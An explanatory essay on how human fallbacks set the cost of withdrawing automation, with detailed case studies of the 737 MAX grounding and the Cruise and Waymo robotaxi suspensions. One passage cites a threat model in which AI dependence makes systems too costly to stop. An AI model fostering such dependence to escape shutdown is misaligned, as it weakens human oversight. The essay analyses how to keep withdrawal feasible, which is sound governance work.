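# Human fallback and the cost of withdrawing automation

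## What a fallback is and how it sets the cost of withdrawal

When a regulator grounds an airliner, airlines can move its passengers to other aircraft, whose pilots and mechanics are already working. Some passengers travel late or not at all, but the service continues. A company that uses AI agents to handle its insurance claims or software code may have no such fallback. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. If the company were ordered to switch its agents off, people would have to decide the claims, and the employees who once did that may have left.

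Both events are withdrawals. A withdrawal takes a deployed automated system out of use, by order or by choice, temporarily or permanently. The EU's AI Act uses the word "recall" for something similar. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the term includes "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system. A partial withdrawal removes the system from some places, tasks or conditions while it keeps running in others. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five corrections for flawed AI models, which O'Brien and colleagues proposed in *Deployment Corrections* (2023): restrict certain users, limit how often anyone may call the model, disable some capabilities, bar some uses, or shut the model down, which is the only full withdrawal of the five.

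A fallback is whatever can do the work once the system is gone: people, older equipment, a rival supplier or another model. A human fallback consists of enough people with the skill, tools and authority to do the work. Passengers moved off a grounded Boeing 737 MAX, for example, still board an aircraft, so their fallback is equipment and crew together. A robotaxi rider who hails a taxi instead relies on a human driver to do what the machine did.

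Three more terms describe how good a fallback is. Coverage is the share of the withdrawn system's output that the fallback delivers at a given moment, from 0 to 100%. Spare capacity is available equipment or staff that are not fully used and can take on extra work at once. Switching cost is the one-off cost of moving to the fallback, such as retraining, rehiring, rebuilding software and recertification. Coverage starts high when the fallback has plenty of spare capacity. If the operator must first rebuild the fallback, coverage starts near zero and the operator also pays the switching cost.

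*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) sorts a firm's AI systems by what the firm could use instead. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort, "degradable" if it could revert to a manual process or a simpler program, and "irreducible" if it could do neither. Shelby's examples are invented, but they show that the category depends little on the AI system itself. A bank's customer service chatbot is degradable if the bank has a staffed contact centre that could handle all the queries. If the bank then cuts contact centre staff because the chatbot works well, the chatbot moves towards irreducible even though its code hasn't changed.

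### The parts of a human fallback

A human fallback needs enough people, current skills, usable tools and records, legal permission to do the work, and time to start. Having more than enough of one rarely makes up for lacking another, so the scarcest tends to limit how much of the work the fallback can cover.

An air traffic failure in Britain on 28 August 2023 provides figures for this. Nobody ordered a withdrawal, but people had to take over the work just as they would have after an order. The software that failed reads the flight plans that airlines file and passes the British portion of each route to controllers. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the failure began with the flight plan for a Los Angeles to Paris flight. The route included Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which shares the code DVL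 with Deauville in France. The software confused the two, computed an exit from British airspace that came before the entry, and shut down to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. A backup system then processed the same plan in the same way and shut down too. The sequence took about 20 seconds. This is a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or discredits both the system and its intended fallback.

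Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour. The software handled roughly 800 an hour in a busy period, so manual coverage was about 7.5%. The main control centre at Swanwick had seven terminals and enough trained staff to use them, because people normally corrected only the few plans that the software rejected. A second centre at Prestwick also had terminals, but the staff there could not use them to enter full plans because they had trained only for minor edits.

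The manual route was safe. The review panel found no reports of safety occurrences resulting directly from the failure, and it credited the staff for that. But the route could handle far too little traffic, so controllers had to hold aircraft on the ground. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel thought the total cost was likely £75 million to £100 million. A fallback built for a few exceptions will pass an inspection that checks only whether it exists, so inspections must also measure how much work it can handle.

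Tools and records are harder to take over from AI agents because staff inherit work in progress. Perez lists effects that no halt can undo: messages already sent, orders and payments already placed, and records already changed. Whoever steps in has to find out which of these happened before doing anything else. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) calls the ability to take over software work "takeoverability". This depends on whether a newly authorised person can identify the current baseline (the agreed starting version of the software), obtain the necessary permissions, stop high-risk agents and restore service. Permissions here include passwords, access rights and any licence required by law, so a qualified claims handler who cannot log in, or cannot lawfully approve a payment, adds nothing to coverage.

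Skill and time depend on each other. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) considers staff who review software changes with the help of an automated checker, which then becomes unavailable. Company policy may assign the checking to those staff, but they may no longer be able to spot the relevant errors, or may lose that ability before more training or outside help takes effect. Deskilling, the loss of a person's or an organisation's ability to do a task because a machine now does it, weakens the fallback without showing up on a staff list. Time is also shortest when it is most needed, and *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) warns that the person best able to help may be busy elsewhere.

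Shelby therefore counts human oversight as a real fallback only if the human path has staff who can still do the work without the AI, and the firm exercises that path often enough to keep it viable. He calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has dismantled the old manual process or let it deteriorate. This test seems right, though strict. It requires a firm to prove its fallback through rehearsal rather than a plan, and rehearsals cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

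### A simple account of the cost

The following account is this reference's own bookkeeping, not a published model. Let V be the value of the service per day. Then:

cost of withdrawal = V × the sum over days of (1 − coverage) + the extra running cost of the fallback + switching cost

The first term is lost service. Suppose V is $1 million and coverage rises evenly from 50% to 100% over 60 days. Coverage then averages 75%, and the 25% shortfall over 60 days equals 15 full days of service, worth $15 million.

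In *Economic Resilience to Disasters* (2009), the economist Adam Rose measures resilience as the share of the maximum possible loss that a business or an economy avoids. In the example, the maximum loss is $60 million and the actual loss is $15 million, so resilience is 75%, the same as average coverage over the period.

The loss in the example depends heavily on how soon the fallback starts and how much it covers. If the fallback takes ten days to deliver anything, the loss rises from $15 million to $25 million. If coverage stays at 7.5% for the whole 60 days, as it would with a manual route on the scale of the British one, the loss is $55.5 million. Early coverage comes mostly from spare capacity, since hiring and retraining take weeks or months.

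Of the other two terms, an operator pays the switching cost once, but the extra running cost continues for as long as the withdrawal lasts. This might be the amount by which claims handlers' wages exceed what the agents cost. At $100,000 a day, it adds $6 million over the 60 days of the example, and after 150 days it exceeds the cost of the lost service. A permanent withdrawal can therefore be expensive even when coverage returns quickly to 100%. A firm that expects its system back in two weeks has little reason to rehire and retrain, so it will probably accept poor coverage and wait, which will turn out to be a bad choice if the two weeks become six months. Partial withdrawal lowers the cost because only part of V is at stake.

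The formula is crude and can put the cost of withdrawal too high or too low. Under it, a day without a tenth of the service costs a tenth of V, but businesses adapt. Power cuts after the 1994 Northridge earthquake reached at most 8.3% of electricity service, and Rose reports that businesses attributed to them a loss of only 1.9% of one day's output in Los Angeles County. Businesses can also catch up on some work later, for example by processing this week's claims on overtime next month. Rose cites estimates that this could cut potential losses by 30% to 99%, depending on the sector. However, customers who go elsewhere during a long interruption may not come back, and that loss continues after coverage has returned to 100%. The formula also leaves out the harm that withdrawal prevents, which an authority has to weigh against the cost.

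### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that human fallback was the deciding condition that let regulators ground the 737 MAX or suspend robotaxis at a bearable cost, because people with other equipment could do the work instead. The second half of the claim is that if companies cut staff and rebuild their processes around AI agents, coverage after a withdrawal will be low and switching cost high, and an authority that foresees this may hold back from an order it would otherwise give.

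O'Brien and colleagues worried in 2023 that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once many downstream applications depended on them, and they expected prepared fallbacks to reduce only some of the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that keeps the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but finds it increasingly hard to do so because it "lacks a workable alternative". Sienicki and Sienicki do not consider this inevitable, because independent fallbacks, retained expertise and tested transitions lower the cost of stopping. Perez identifies S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as the first proposal to take this cost into account. The bill would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

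None of this is evidence that cost has deterred anyone. Perez's own data come closest. In 340 of the 1,213 incidents of AI harm he analysed, a means of stopping the system was available, but nobody used it and the system kept running. This category does not separate cases where stopping looked too expensive from cases where nobody thought of it, so cost may have been a deterrent, but the figure does not show that it was.

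There are also other reasons why the past withdrawals may have been cheap:

- The system was a small part of its market. If it carries 2% of the traffic, its competitors need to raise their output by only about 2% to replace it. If it carries 40%, they need to raise theirs by two thirds.
- The manufacturer paid. Compensation does not reduce the total in the formula, but it moves the cost away from the operators, who might otherwise have fought the order or pressed for an early end to it.
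- Demand was low. A service that few people want that month has a low V, and the staff and equipment that could replace it are more likely to stand idle.

The effects of market share and demand are hard to separate from that of the fallback, because they work partly through it. A small system is easy to cover, and a slack market has spare capacity. If withdrawing a small system in a slack market with a good fallback causes little disruption, there is no way to tell from that case which of the three mattered. The effect of compensation is easier to separate, because payments can be traced and they change who complains rather than how many flights or rides are lost.

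The claim would gain support if, of two systems of similar size, the one without a ready human fallback proved much more costly to withdraw. It would lose support if a withdrawal cost little even though hardly anyone could do the work, or if an authority ordered a withdrawal knowing that coverage would be poor. Evidence of deterrence is scarcer than evidence of cost because an authority that decides against an order due to the likely cost leaves no withdrawal to study.

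## The Boeing 737 MAX grounding

On 13 March 2019 the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), banned flights by the Boeing 737 MAX, a fuel-efficient airliner in service for less than two years. Two of the planes had crashed within five months, one off Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The magazine Flying linked both accidents to the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic flight-control function that forced the nose down because of faulty input from a single sensor, and neither crew could recover from the dive.

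The ban applied to US airlines everywhere and to all airlines in US territory, according to the FAA's *CAN 2019 05* (2019), a notice to foreign regulators. Many of those regulators had already imposed their own bans, so the whole world fleet stopped flying. The FAA had also grounded the Boeing 787 in 2013 after a series of battery fires, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019). The MAX ban lasted until 18 November 2020, far longer than expected in March 2019. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) still required airlines to correct the fault, train pilots and carry out maintenance before their aircraft could return to service.

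The fallback was other aircraft, mostly older ones, flown by pilots as before. Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, explain that Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's new engines sat further forward and higher off the ground, which made the aircraft less stable. The older 737s have different engines and do not need the function. A pilot who moved from a MAX to an older 737 therefore had no extra task to do by hand, and any loss of manual flying skill mattered little. The case shows how well one aircraft and its crew can replace another, but it provides little evidence about how well people can replace automation.

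### Pilots and aircraft

The MAX and the older 737s share one type rating, the qualification a pilot needs to fly a particular type of aircraft. MAX pilots could therefore switch to older 737s immediately after the ban, without retraining. Boeing had wanted this similarity for commercial reasons. According to Divakaruni and Navarro, it made MCAS work without pilot input to keep training requirements low. The design choice that contributed to the crashes also made the withdrawal easier. However, pilots needed new training before they could go back to the MAX in 2020.

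A shared rating does not help when the replacement aircraft comes from another family. American Airlines cancelled one of its two daily MAX flights on a route to Quito and used a larger Boeing 757 for the other, according to The Points Guy's *How US Airlines Are Dealing with the Grounding of the 737 MAX* (2019). American had to find a 757-qualified crew for that flight elsewhere in its schedule.

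The fallback seems to have been short of aircraft, not pilots. Southwest Airlines' *Exhibit 99.1 4th Quarter 2019 Financial Results* (2020) attributes the company's reduced flying to a "fleet deficit". Southwest kept its employees, so it still had pilots with current skills, valid licences and time to spare. It estimated that the grounding added about five percentage points to its 2019 non-fuel costs per seat-mile (one seat flown one mile), mainly because it was spreading overheads over fewer flights.

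### Three airlines, three amounts of slack

Only three US airlines flew the MAX, which made up 72 of the about 2,500 planes in their combined fleet. The flight shares in the table come from *How U.S. Airlines Are Reacting to the Grounding* (Dobush, 2019), and the March cancellations come from *Grounded 737 Max Planes Could Mean Flight Cancellations for Weeks, Airlines Say* (Kelleher, 2019). The July figures come from Michigan Public's *Airlines Cancel Boeing Max Flights Into November; Holiday Flights Could Be Next*.

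| | Southwest | American | United |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX jets grounded | 34 | 24 | 14 |
| MAX share of daily flights | under 5% of 4,000 | 1.3% of 6,700 | 0.8% of 4,800 |
| Cancellations per day, late March | 130 | 90 | none expected |
| Cancellations per day, July | 150 | 115 | 40 to 45 |

American and Southwest replaced few of their MAX flights. American had been flying 85 a day and cancelled about that many. Southwest told The Points Guy that the MAX operated about 4% of its daily flights, or roughly 160. It cancelled 130 and so replaced only about a fifth of them. Of the three airlines, only United covered its MAX flights at first, by swapping in other aircraft.

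Coverage was higher when measured in passengers than in flights. *With Boeing 737 Max Grounding, Airlines Expect a Short-Term Hit* (Porter, 2019) reports that in March the Canadian airline WestJet expected to cover about 75% of its MAX flights with other aircraft but to look after about 86% of the passengers booked on them. The difference comes from empty seats on flights that were running anyway. An airline that fills 83% of its seats, about Southwest's level, and then drops 4% of its flights can still carry every passenger if it fills 86.5% of the remaining seats. American tried to cancel flights only on routes it flew several times a day, so that passengers could take another one.

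Averages overstate how useful this kind of spare capacity is, though, because the empty seats tend to be on flights that few people want. Southwest had to rebuild its autumn schedule in a hurry and ended up with more off-peak flights and fewer peak flights than it wanted. In the last quarter of 2019, it filled a slightly smaller share of its seats than a year earlier, even though it offered fewer seats.

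United's experience is the most instructive because its coverage got worse over time, even though it had months to adapt. It covered all its MAX flights in March, but cancelled 40 to 45 flights a day in July and planned to cancel about 60 a day in August, 70 in September and 95 in October. Part of the reason was seasonal, since aircraft that stand idle in March are busy in July. Within days of the ban, United had warned investors that the effect would probably worsen if the ban ran into the summer. Chicago Tribune's *How Boeing 737 Max's grounding hits airlines and passengers* described how United flew Boeing 777s and 787s, large long-haul jets, from San Francisco to Maui and from Houston to Los Angeles. To keep aircraft in service, it also put off work, such as Wi-Fi installation, that it would still have to do later. Because United moved aircraft between routes, passengers who had never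 booked a MAX could also have their flights cancelled.

Growth is the other part of the reason. United's 14 jets had flown about 40 flights a day in March, so they cannot account for 95 cancellations a day in October. Most of those flights must have depended on aircraft that United had expected to receive during the year. Southwest, similarly, had planned to have 75 MAX jets by the end of 2019, but Boeing failed to deliver 41 of them, more than half. A withdrawal removes an operator's planned growth as well as its existing service, so spare capacity that could replace the existing service may be far too small to cover the growth too.

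### Leased jets and old jets

Airlines could find more aircraft quickly either by keeping jets they had meant to retire or by renting someone else's. Southwest planned to retire 18 jets in 2019 but deferred 7 of those retirements to cover part of the gap. Another 5 slipped into 2020, so it retired only 6 older 737s by the end of the year. Keeping old jets is cheap and fast, but it is limited by how many are near the end of their service.

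George Ferguson, an analyst whom Porter quoted, warned that the world did not have enough used or parked aircraft to replace the more than 350 jets that regulators had grounded. He estimated that renting a used replacement would cost about $250,000 a month, or $8.5 million a month for all 34 of Southwest's grounded jets. At that rate, renting 75 jets from mid-March to the end of December would have cost Southwest about $180 million, less than a quarter of the loss it reported for the year. An airline would have chosen to rent if the jets and the arrangements for flying them had been available. Ferguson's price applied to the few aircraft on the market, so it is a poor guide to what replacing the whole grounded fleet would have cost.

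Leasing helped more outside the United States. Many airlines there took aircraft on a wet lease, in which the owner supplies both the jet and the crew, so they rented the human fallback too. In Aviation Week's *Airlines count the cost of 737 Max grounding* (2019), the consultant Carl Denton said that recent airline bankruptcies had left many aircraft available and that European rates had "softened significantly" since 2018, when a shortage of such aircraft had contributed to several airline failures. If the ban had come a year earlier, airlines might have found no jets to rent. Most had secured leases only until mid-July, when they hoped the MAX would be back, and Denton saw the short-term options running out. Extra demand was already pushing prices up. The travel company TUI expected to spend €200 million on covering its missing MAX jets until mid-July.

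On some routes, the MAX had no close substitute. The older 737-800 lacked the range for certain transatlantic routes, so airlines that had used the MAX there needed much bigger aircraft or had to give up the route. Air Canada suspended flights to London Heathrow from Halifax and St John's, and Icelandair scrapped its planned return to Cleveland. Overall coverage for the MAX was therefore an average across routes that differed in whether an older jet could replace it.

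### The bill and who paid it

Southwest estimated that the grounding reduced its 2019 operating income by $828 million, or a little over a fifth, to about $3 billion. It had planned to expand capacity by nearly 5%, but capacity fell by 1.6%. It stopped flying from Newark and cut flights elsewhere to free aircraft for its new Hawaii routes. The effect on income grew over the year, with $313 million of the reduction coming in the last three months, as undelivered jets accumulated in storage.

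Despite the grounding, 2019 was Southwest's 47th profitable year in a row, with record revenue of $22.4 billion. Customers bore part of the grounding's cost. The company attributed about one percentage point of its 3.7% rise in revenue per seat-mile to the grounding, because fewer seats meant higher revenue on each.

American reported in July that it had already lost $185 million in revenue because of the grounding. United told investors in March that it was seeing no significant operational or financial effect. Delta Air Lines, which had no MAX jets and picked up some of its rivals' passengers, described its gain as small.

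In December 2019 Southwest Airlines (2019) announced a confidential agreement under which Boeing would compensate it for "a portion" of its projected losses, and the airline's directors responded by awarding employees about $125 million in extra profit-sharing. Southwest recorded nearly all the compensation as a reduction in the cost of its MAX jets, which lowers depreciation in later years but barely reduced the 2019 loss, so the $828 million is close to the full loss before compensation. Southwest also reported $400 million of "supplier proceeds" for 2019, which it set against its spending on aircraft. If that money came from Boeing, as seems likely, it equalled just under half of the year's loss, with further payments due in 2020. Boeing's own costs were much larger. Divakaruni and Navarro cite a CNN estimate of $21 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees, excluding cancelled orders.

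### What missing capacity did to fares

Divakaruni and Navarro used ticket prices to examine whether American and United had more slack than Southwest, which cancellation counts do not show. They reasoned that an airline with idle aircraft can absorb a withdrawal at little cost, while one without them will raise fares to ration its seats.

The official US traffic statistics recorded no MAX flights, so the study used data from the OpenSky Network to identify which airlines had flown the MAX on which routes. OpenSky is a group of volunteers and researchers whose ground receivers pick up the signals that aircraft broadcast in flight. The study matched these records with a 10% sample of domestic tickets that the US Department of Transportation collects every quarter. The combined data cover 11 airlines from the start of 2018 to the end of 2019. The main analysis has 28,320 observations, each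 of which is one airline's average economy fare on one route in one quarter. The study left out 2020 because the effects of the pandemic would have overwhelmed all others.

The difference-in-differences design compares the change in fares after the grounding on routes where an airline had used the MAX with the change over the same period on routes where it had not. The gap between the two changes is the effect of the grounding if fares on both sets of routes would otherwise have moved together. They did so before the grounding, which supports that assumption. Exposure is measured as the share of an airline's flying hours on a route that MAX jets had provided in the same quarter of 2018, so a route with a tenth of its hours on the MAX counts as 0.1. The main estimates also control for distance, whether the route serves one of the airline's hubs, and anything that affected all of an airline's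 routes in a given quarter.

Behind this stands an equation for the fare an airline will choose:

p* = c + ∂K/∂q − q ÷ (∂q/∂p)

Here p* is the fare and q is the number of passengers on the route. The first term, c, is the running cost, mostly fuel, of carrying one more passenger in the aircraft the airline is using. The second, ∂K/∂q, is the cost of obtaining the capacity to carry that passenger. The last term is the airline's markup over cost. Fewer people fly as fares rise, so ∂q/∂p is negative, and subtracting the last term adds to the fare.

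The capacity term, ∂K/∂q, depends on how much spare capacity an airline has. When some of its jets are idle, the term is close to zero because one more seat costs little beyond fuel and crew. Once every jet is busy, the airline has to take the seat from another flight, and the cost is what that flight would have earned from it. Economists call this a shadow price because it appears on no invoice. Grounding the MAX raised c for all three airlines because their other aircraft burned more fuel, but it should have raised ∂K/∂q steeply only for an airline already near its capacity limit.

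The estimates fit that prediction, at least for Southwest. The table shows them for a route that the airline had flown only with the MAX. Standard errors, which measure statistical uncertainty, are in brackets.

| Airline | Change in average fare | Rise in fuel cost per seat |
|---|---|---|
| Southwest | +$41.2 (8.1) | $8.2 (0.9) |
| American | +$8.4 (5.7) | $2.7 (0.3) |
| United | −$8.7 (16.5) | $3.9 (1.0) |

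Southwest's fares rose by five times as much as its fuel cost. On a route flown entirely by the MAX, fares rose by $41.2 and fuel cost by $8.2 per passenger. Few routes were close to all-MAX, however. The MAX had provided about 10% of the flying on Southwest's affected routes, so the typical fare rise was $4.12, or 1.7% of the average fare, and the matching rise in fuel cost was 82 cents. The paper's introduction compares a fare rise of about $4 with a cost rise of about $8 per passenger, which makes it look as if costs rose more than fares, but the $4 is for a typical affected route and the $8 is for an all-MAX one.

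Southwest's fares seem to have risen by more than its extra fuel cost, but the estimate of five times that cost depends on choices in the analysis. When Divakaruni and Navarro compare Southwest with other airlines on the same route, the estimated rise falls from $41.2 to $19.9, or about 2.4 times the fuel cost. They attribute the drop to competitors raising their own fares on those routes. Two other features of the analysis lower the multiple. First, they estimate that Southwest burned an extra 0.35 gallons per seat per 100 kilometres, although by their own figures an older 737 burns only 0.19 gallons more than a MAX. A lower fuel cost would make the multiple larger. Second, their method removes any fare rise that Southwest applied across its whole network, which is a likely response when an airline can move aircraft between routes. They also infer the capacity cost from the part of the fare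 rise that fuel cannot explain, rather than observe it directly, and a higher markup could account for some of that part.

Divakaruni and Navarro conclude that fares at American and United rose in line with operating costs. Their estimates are consistent with this but do not establish it. United's estimate is negative, but so uncertain that its fares could have risen or fallen considerably. The best estimate of American's fare increase is three times its extra fuel cost, but in dollars it is not clearly different from zero. The increase is clearer in percentage terms, at about 4% on an all-MAX route, and was concentrated among American's more expensive tickets. The results do support the conclusion that Southwest's fares rose much more than either rival's for the same loss of MAX flying on a route.

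The airlines' fleets may explain this. Southwest flew only 737s, which kept its training and maintenance costs down, and had about 700 older ones alongside its MAX jets. American and United each had several hundred Boeing and Airbus jets of similar size, hundreds of larger aircraft and about 500 smaller ones, and they used their aircraft less intensively. Because Southwest flew a single type, its pilots were the most interchangeable of the three airlines', but it had the fewest other aircraft to use in place of the MAX.

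The grounding also affected passengers unevenly. The price of Southwest's cheapest tickets did not change detectably, while fares three quarters of the way up its range rose by about 23% on an all-MAX route, or a little over 2% on a typical one. People who can't shift their travel dates tend to buy these more expensive tickets. Across the three airlines, the fare increase in the first full quarter after the ban was nearly twice that of the following six months, so part of the increase faded as airlines reorganised.

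### Fleet share, compensation and the slump of 2020

The MAX made up only about 3% of the three airlines' aircraft and, according to the business strategist Nawal Taneja in Aviation Week, about 1.5% of world capacity. This small share largely explains why the public barely noticed the grounding as a national problem. In July 2019, an economist at the booking app Hopper had still not seen a large effect on national capacity or prices.

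The MAX's share of an airline's fleet doesn't explain the differences between airlines so well. The MAX accounted for 5.1% of American's single-aisle jets (excluding its smallest aircraft) and 5.0% of Southwest's, yet only Southwest's fares rose steeply. This is close to a comparison of two equally exposed airlines with unequal fallbacks, but American also had hundreds of larger and smaller aircraft, so the MAX was a much smaller part of its total flying. Those other aircraft gave American spare capacity and also reduced its exposure, which makes the two effects hard to separate. United was missing the same 14 jets in March and in July, but it went from covering every flight to cancelling dozens a day as its spare capacity disappeared, although missed deliveries also contributed.

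The MAX made up a small share of the fleet partly because of when the grounding happened. Southwest expected to have 113 MAX jets by the end of 2020, more than three times the number it had to park in March 2019. If the fault had been discovered at the end of 2020, in a normal market, the same grounding order would have been much harder to absorb.

The prospect of compensation may have discouraged airlines from opposing the grounding order, though compensation did not replace any flights. On the day of the ban, analysts at Raymond James told investors that airlines would probably recover their extra costs from insurers or Boeing, and Norwegian Air said within days that it would seek reimbursement. But the payments came late and covered only part of Southwest's loss, and airlines had to obey the order whether or not they were compensated. Southwest's accounts suggest that it could have survived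 2019 without the payments.

The collapse in air travel in 2020 came too late to affect the first year of the grounding. Southwest reported that demand was still healthy in January 2020, and it was planning its summer around a shortage of aircraft. The cancellations, the $828 million and the fare rises all date from 2019, when demand was strong. From the spring of 2020 airlines had far more jets than they could fill, so they lost few flights by leaving the MAX on the ground. The pandemic therefore explains why the last eight months or so of the ban were bearable. United's cancellations and Southwest's quarterly losses had been rising, which suggests that without the pandemic a twenty-month grounding would have cost considerably more than it did.

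### Whether cost delayed the order

The FAA was slow to ground the 737 MAX. After the first crash, in October 2018, it let the aircraft keep flying and issued an emergency directive on 7 November warning that a faulty sensor could cause a dive. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, it waited three days to order a grounding, while dozens of other countries grounded their fleets. Boeing recommended suspending the whole world fleet on the day of the FAA's order, the aviation news outlet AIN (2019) reported.

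The US Transportation Department's inspector general later reviewed the delay. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that FAA officials said they had waited because "they wanted more detailed data", and that the reviewers found support for this in emails from the time. NBC San Diego carried a report that individual engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the aircraft because the two accidents looked alike, but senior officials overruled them. Shepardson, a reporter, described a preliminary analysis, drafted on 12 March, in which one engineer estimated the risk to the fleet at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. HSToday reported that the inspector general nonetheless found the agency's steps consistent with its usual process for assessing risk after an accident.

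No evidence shows that the cost to airlines or passengers contributed to the delay. The reason on record is that officials wanted better data. This is consistent with how the FAA explained the order, citing new information about similarities between the two flights. Officials could have considered cost without recording it, but that is a guess.

The length of the ban is better evidence on this point than its start. In June 2019 FAA test pilots found a further problem with the aircraft, and the agency kept the ban in place through the following winter, even as Southwest's losses rose each month and airlines repeatedly postponed the aircraft's planned return. However, the ban affected a few dozen aircraft at three profitable airlines, and most people in the United States who wanted to fly still could.

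## Robotaxi suspensions in the United States

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel. Suspending robotaxis tests human fallback more directly than grounding the 737 MAX did, because human drivers take their place. Most of these drivers work through Uber and Lyft, the two largest American ride-hailing companies, using their own cars and choosing their own hours. Riders book them by phone, as they would a robotaxi.

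### Cruise in October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing them into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked hard and stopped. But its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet.

The next day Cruise showed a video of the accident to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The video ended when the car first stopped. In its suspension order, the California DMV (2023) said that Cruise had not disclosed the second movement and that the department had learned of it from another government agency. GM's *2023 Form 10-K*, an annual report to investors, states more mildly that regulators "perceived" that Cruise's representatives "were not explicit"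 about the second movement.

On 24 October, eleven days after receiving the full footage, the DMV suspended Cruise's two permits for driverless cars, one for carrying the public and one for testing. The suspension took effect at once and had no end date. Cruise could demand a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), Cruise kept a third permit, for testing with a safety driver in the car. The order therefore withdrew automation only partly, although it stopped all of Cruise's driverless rides in California.

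Cruise went further than the order required and on 26 October stopped its driverless cars everywhere, including in Phoenix, Austin and Houston, where the California DMV has no authority. Smart Cities Dive (2023) reported that the Houston service was two weeks old and that Cruise planned to keep offering rides with a human driver on board. Cruise soon paused those rides too, so it did not use its own staff as a fallback.

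Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 cars, but Cruise counted them from two years of software releases, so fewer may have been carrying passengers when the service stopped. Riders in San Francisco and Phoenix could switch to Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, but it was still very small. Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025) used card payments to estimate that Waymo took about 1% of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending two years after its launch there in August 2021. At the end of 2023, Uber had 63% and Lyft 35%. Human drivers who were already working must have provided nearly all the replacement rides.

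The pause removed little service. Cruise's revenue for 2023 was $102 million. Even if all of it came from rides before the pause, which is unlikely, it would average only about $340,000 a day across all cities.

GM bore most of the loss. Cruise had never sold its cars to anyone else, so it had no customers like the airlines to compensate. GM recorded $0.5 billion in restructuring charges for the pause and Cruise's change of strategy. Cruise lost $2.7 billion that year and laid off nearly a quarter of its workers (Smart Cities Dive, 2024). Much of that loss was probably the normal cost of developing the technology.

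Cruise never recovered its robotaxi business. In December 2024 GM stopped funding it, citing the time and money needed to expand and "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market" (GM, 2024). By then GM had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). Waymo had grown while Cruise was off the road, and by January 2025 it accounted for more than 14% of San Francisco's ride-hailing spending. The suspension hardly inconvenienced the public, but it gave Waymo more than a year to win riders. It was probably not the only reason for GM's decision.

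San Francisco's City Attorney also welcomed the order in *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), and repeated the city's request that another state regulator reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion. That approval also covered Waymo, so reversing it could have restricted Waymo's service because of Cruise's accident. Such a common-mode failure would have left riders with only human drivers.

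The DMV did not discuss in either of its documents how Cruise's riders would travel, and it probably had no need to. The Cruise case fits the claim that human fallback made withdrawal tolerable, but it fits equally well with the rival explanation that Cruise's market share was small.

### Waymo's pauses and the freeway ban

In May 2026, Waymo was providing 500,000 trips a week, or about 71,000 a day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*. The company withdrew all or part of its service several times that year.

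| Start | Who decided | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Waymo | All rides in six southern cities | Service in other cities |
| May 2026 | Waymo | Freeway rides in four markets | Street rides |
| 11 November 2026 | California DMV, then Waymo elsewhere | Freeway rides in five markets | Street rides and freeway tests with a person at the wheel |
| 18 November 2026 | Waymo | All rides in the San Francisco Bay Area | Service in other cities |

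The May pause in six cities followed floods. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, which swept it into a creek. A month later in Atlanta, a car carrying a journalist repeatedly tried to cross flooded streets and then left her stranded. Waymo stopped service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, but had resumed it in some of them by the time AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) was published. Waymo also recalled nearly 3,800 cars. Under American car law, a recall requires the manufacturer to fix a defect but does not by itself take the cars off the road, unlike a recall under the EU's AI Act.

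Waymo first paused freeway rides the same month, in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, after its cars had driven into construction zones. It updated its software and resumed freeway rides in July, but the fix wasn't enough. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

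The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. The DMV also said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction, so the May pause may not have been entirely Waymo's choice.

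Waymo responded by stopping commercial freeway rides in every market that had them. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had such rides: the four from May plus Austin. Street service continued in all five. Waymo told the Associated Press that it was still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban applied to Waymo's permits for public service and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

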